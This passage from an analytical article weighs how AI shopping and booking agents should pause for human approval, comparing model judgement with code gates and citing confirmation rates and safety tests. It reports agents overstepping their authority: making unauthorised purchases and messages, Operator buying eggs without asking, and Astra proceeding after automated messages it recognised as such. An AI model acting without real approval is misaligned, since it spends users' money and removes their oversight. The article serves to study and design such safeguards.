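Requiring the same number of approvals for every purchase therefore makes little sense. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study had similar instincts. One wanted frequent checks for an elaborate purchase like a trip, but only a final check for groceries.

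But if more prompts made people less attentive and detection fell by 12 percentage points, as it did between the early and late prompts in Anthropic's test, the traveller would lose an average of $0.48 per trip as well as the time spent on the prompts.

False alarms can cost more than the $0.80 benefit. If the additional prompts lead travellers to spoil one correct booking in 100, at the same cost of $200, the average loss would be about $1.96 per trip. This is a reason to offer simple choices such as "approve" and "reject" instead of letting people rewrite the agent's actions, as participants could in *Plan-Then-Execute*.

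### Abandoned purchases

Sellers may also lose sales, because some buyers may give up when they face another step. None of the experiments above gives a figure for this in AI assistants, and Manic (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Is Not The Next Voice Shopping*, calls shopping through agents "still unproven".

Even a small loss of customers could lead a travel company to drop the prompts, even though its customers are better off with them. If the company earns $40 per trip and two in every 100 customers leave because of the extra prompts, it loses an average of $0.80 per trip, which equals the traveller's benefit in the main example.

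An abandonment rate, like an acceptance rate, doesn't show why people made their choice. It combines travellers who see the $200 fee and decide not to book, as the approval is meant to allow, with those who leave because the page is slow. Companies would need to count these cases separately before blaming the prompts for lost sales.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A useful experiment would have people make 50 purchases through an agent over about a month. They would have a budget and keep whatever they didn't spend, so mistakes would cost them money. Half the people would approve each purchase on one page, and the other half through three prompts. Both groups would see the same facts, taken from the same seller data.

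One purchase in 50 would contain a planted error, such as a wrong date, a higher cancellation fee or an email to the wrong person. This matches the 2% rate in the example and keeps participants from expecting a mistake every time. The researchers would randomly place the error at the fifth or the 45th purchase, to separate the effect of habituation from some people's tendency to click quickly. They would record how many errors people caught before payment, how many correct purchases they rejected, how long they took and how often they gave up.

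To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70%, the researchers would need about 93 people in each of the four groups, or 372 in total. They would need a larger sample to measure precisely how the gap between the two designs changes over time.

The case for several approvals would be strong if three prompts caught more errors than one page at both the fifth and the 45th purchase, without many more false alarms. If the advantage disappeared by the 45th purchase, one page would be better for people who let an agent do their weekly shopping, though three prompts might still suit someone who books two trips a year.

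## Whether the agent or the tool should enforce the pause

Developers can make an agent pause for approval in two ways. They can train or instruct the model to ask before each consequential step, or they can add a *gate*, which is ordinary code that blocks the step without proof of approval, as `confirm_trip` does. The model sometimes fails to ask, whereas a gate blocks every unapproved step it covers. But a gate works only where someone has built one, while a model can recognise a purchase on almost any website.

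### Leaving the pause to the model

Many shops have no interface for agents, only a website. Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, used these sites much as a person would, through the screen, cursor and keyboard. This makes it hard for the runtime to detect when to pause, because "Place order" and "Next page" are both clicks. The model, however, can read the page and identify which click spends money.

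In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's instructions to Operator. Operator had to get confirmation before the "final step of any task with external side effects", such as a purchase or a message, but not before adding items to a cart. This one instruction applied to every shop Operator might visit, without the shops having to change anything.

Instructions are also easy to adjust. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* says developers can write their own confirmation policies to suit the level of risk they accept. A family could tell its agent to reorder milk without asking but to check before buying anything unfamiliar. "Unfamiliar" is hard to define in code, but a model can usually make a reasonable guess at what it covers.

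The model can also avoid unnecessary delays. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's newest flagship model can ask a question while coding and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes assumptions about minor points but waits on consequential decisions. However, the model itself judges which decisions are consequential.

### How often agents ask

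OpenAI has published measurements of how often its agents ask for confirmation since the *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report that accompanied Operator's launch. OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. When a task called for confirmation, Operator asked for it 92% of the time on average. If that rate held for shopping, Operator would complete 80 of every 1,000 purchases without asking.

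OpenAI (2025) repeated the test in May with a version of Operator based on its o3 model. Later figures come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The first column of rates below shows an overall average for 2025 and a "general confirmation" score for 2026, so the two years may not be directly comparable.

| Date | System | Overall or general | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
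|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | 92% | Not reported | Not reported |
| May 2025 | Operator with o3 | 94% | 100% | Not reported |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% | 99% |

OpenAI says the 91% for ChatGPT agent is an underestimate because of problems with the test. The same system card gives the two versions of Operator slightly lower scores than before, 90.8% and 92.1%, so a change of a point or two means little.

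Agents ask for confirmation more reliably before payments than before risky actions in general. But a score of 100% doesn't show that an agent always asks. If OpenAI spread its 607 tasks evenly, each category would contain about 30. An agent that asked in all 30 could still fail to ask before up to 9.5% of purchases, at the 95% confidence level.

Newer models aren't necessarily better at this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98%, which implies 20 unconfirmed purchases in 1,000, while GPT-5.5 and Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, both scored 100%. The system card doesn't state how many transactions OpenAI tested, so the drop could be chance. However, OpenAI found that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, though it still rarely did.

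In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi worries that these high rates may not hold for actions nobody thought to test. For example, a free trial that turns into a paid subscription may not look like a purchase when the agent signs up.

These percentages also don't count unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% and be almost useless, so the case for model judgement needs evidence that agents don't ask when they don't need to.

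### Tests designed to provoke mistakes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the mistakes the company's models make in harder conditions, using simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when it must get approval and that users get by default.

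| Model | Unauthorised transactions, without and with the policy | Unauthorised messages, without and with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% → 5.3% | 15.6% → 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% → 4.6% | 10.6% → 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% → 7.4% | 12.9% → 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% → 4.3% | 1.7% → 1.4% |

Written instructions cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, and Astra made far fewer than Sol even without them. But 4.3% is still 43 in every 1,000 of these deliberately difficult tasks. The rate should be lower in ordinary shopping, though the tests can't show by how much.

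The policy helped less with messages than with payments, and it had no measurable effect on how Astra handled private data. Astra sent data where it shouldn't have in 4.3% of tests without the policy and 4.5% with it. A traveller worried about a passport number would therefore want more protection than an instruction telling the agent to ask first.

An agent may also ask for approval and then act without it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges, and OpenAI's system card includes the results. Astra often sought the user's permission for certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. These challenges are very different from booking a flight, and Astra may have acted differently because it suspected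 a simulation. Still, the result is a good reason not to let the model decide whether approval has arrived.

### What benchmarks score

The airline part of τ-bench, the public customer-service benchmark used in the Atomix and Cordon papers, requires the agent to get explicit confirmation before it changes a booking. But τ-bench grades the result mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one, so an agent that changes the right flight without asking can still pass.

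ST-WebAgentBench tests agents on websites and scores user consent as one of its safety criteria. This is more informative for staged approval than scoring only whether the purchase was correct, because a purchase can be correct without being approved. A traveller may want a $420 flight but still object if the agent buys it before they have checked with their manager.

### Actions nobody approved

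In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that Operator had bought eggs for one of its journalists without asking first. OpenAI's launch report, published weeks earlier, had listed purchases among the actions that needed confirmation.

A quote followed by a separate confirmation would have stopped the purchase, as long as the shop refused any order without proof of approval. A signed mandate would also have worked if the payment company had required one. A hold would have made no difference, because the problem wasn't that the eggs might sell out. An outbox in the runtime would have helped only if the software could detect that this click placed an order.

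OpenAI's own tests of Operator produced other mistakes. Before adding safeguards, it gave the agent 100 tasks like those it expected from users, including purchases and managing email. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have fixed eight of them within minutes, but the other five were potentially severe or hard to reverse. Different designs would have caught them:

| Mistake | What could have stopped or repaired it |
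|---|---|
| Ordering the wrong item for food delivery | An approval page that shows the item beside the user's request |
| Sending an email to the wrong person | A separate sending step, with the recipient included in the approval |
| Removing email labels in bulk, on two occasions | A record of the old labels, so that software could restore them |
| Setting a medication reminder for the wrong date | Code that compares the date with the one the user gave |

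The reminder could have done the most harm, yet it didn't spend money, commit the user to anything or send anything to a third party, so an approval step limited to purchases and messages would not have covered it. OpenAI estimates that asking for confirmation reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, which is a strong argument for having the model ask before as many kinds of action as possible.

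### Making the step impossible without approval

TanStack's *Tool Approval Flow*, the documentation for a set of programming tools, describes a gate that takes one setting. A developer adds `needsApproval: true` to a tool, and the software then pauses each call for approval, much as LangChain's does. The pause therefore doesn't depend on the model requesting approval.

The prompt in TanStack's example tool, `purchase_item`, shows the user an item, quantity and price, all supplied by the model. If the model misread the price, the user would approve the wrong figure. The tool also calculates the total as price times quantity, which leaves out delivery and tax. The approval gate guarantees that the user sees a question, but the shop still has to provide an accurate quote.

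This gate is in the agent's own software, so it protects only people whose agents use it. If the shop enforces the pause, it protects customers whichever agent they use. That matters because models differ so much, and a shop may not know which model is placing an order or what safeguards surround it. On another OpenAI test, of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the share of tasks with unintended outcomes ranged from 2.4% for Astra to 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three models from its competitor Anthropic scored between 9.5% and 18.3%. OpenAI ran these comparisons itself, without the extra safeguards its products normally use.

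The benefit of a gate depends on which questions the agent skips. Suppose again that 2% of purchases contain an error and people catch half the errors they are asked about. In 1,000 purchases, a gate would show people all 20 errors, and they would catch 10. An agent that skipped 8% of its questions at random would show them about 18, and they would catch about nine, so the gate would prevent only about one more bad purchase.

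But agents may be more likely to fail to ask for approval when they have misunderstood the task. An agent that reads "find some eggs" as "buy some eggs" may think it already has permission. If the agent failed to ask about half of its errors, people would see only 10 and catch five. The gate would then prevent five more bad purchases than letting the agent decide when to ask.

### What gates cost

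The most obvious drawback is unnecessary approval requests. If an agent buys milk twice a week and each approval takes 15 seconds, its owner spends 26 minutes a year approving the purchases. The owner also gets more used to clicking "approve" without reading.

A gate doesn't have to require new approval for every purchase, though. The owner could approve a limit in advance, such as $20 per order from one supermarket, and the gate could let those purchases through. An open mandate works this way. The rule would still be cruder than a model's judgement, because it would allow a $19 box of the wrong milk as well as the usual order.

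The second drawback is that a shop has to change its checkout before it can demand proof of approval, and a small shop may never do so. A gate at the payment stage, like the one in ChatGPT Wallet, partly avoids this problem because it works on ordinary shops' websites. It wouldn't help if the agent were logged in to a shop that already had the user's card details.

Gates also depend on someone labelling the tools correctly, and Atomix let messages through when its labels were wrong. If a payment tool is marked "read-only", the gate misses every payment made with that tool, whereas a model that skips 2% of its approval questions might fail at any shop. The gate's error is worse while it lasts, but a developer can find the wrong label and fix it for every later purchase. Retraining a model to ask more often doesn't guarantee that it will always ask.

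### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of enforcement is to let the model add questions but never skip the ones that code requires. For the $720 trip, code would require approval before `confirm_trip`, regardless of the model's judgement. The model could still add a question if it detected that the flight landed after the last train. On a website where code doesn't enforce approval, the model's judgement would be the main protection.

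ChatGPT Wallet already comes close to this. The dots that use it ran on GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI introduced them in September 2026. OpenAI trains Astra to ask before consequential actions, and the Wallet's payment token adds a check that doesn't depend on Astra asking.

Another combination, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, uses a second model to examine certain actions before they run and ordinary software to block those the model judges unsafe. On OpenAI's test of computer tasks, this reduced unintended outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. The smaller improvement for Astra may mean that its remaining mistakes look reasonable to a second model too. The traveller might catch some of those, because only they know which day they meant to travel.

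More automatic checks also mean more interruptions. OpenAI says the safety checks around Astra sometimes pause or stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for developers using Astra through OpenAI's API, the task stops. The check needs to happen before the first purchase to avoid leaving a trip partly booked.

Operator had a cruder safeguard for websites where mistakes could be especially serious, such as email services. In *watch mode*, the software paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This works without the website's help, and the software doesn't have to recognise which click needs approval. But someone who has to watch an agent book a flight gains little over booking it themselves, and they can watch the screen without agreeing to what the agent does.

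For small purchases, better measurements could justify relying on the model alone to decide when to ask for approval. A developer would need to observe about 3,000 ordinary purchases with no failure to ask when the agent should have, to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. The developer would also need to count unnecessary questions. If the agent asked far less often than a gate with a spending limit, and its owner reported no more unwanted purchases than with the gate, the gate would add little.

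The case for gates would be stronger if agents mostly skipped asking for approval when they had misunderstood the request. Developers could test this by giving agents tasks such as "find a flight" and "book a flight" and comparing how often each leads to an unapproved purchase. They would also need to measure what share of real purchases pass through a gate. If agents made half their purchases on websites with saved cards, even a perfect gate at the payment stage would leave the model to decide whether to pause before those purchases.
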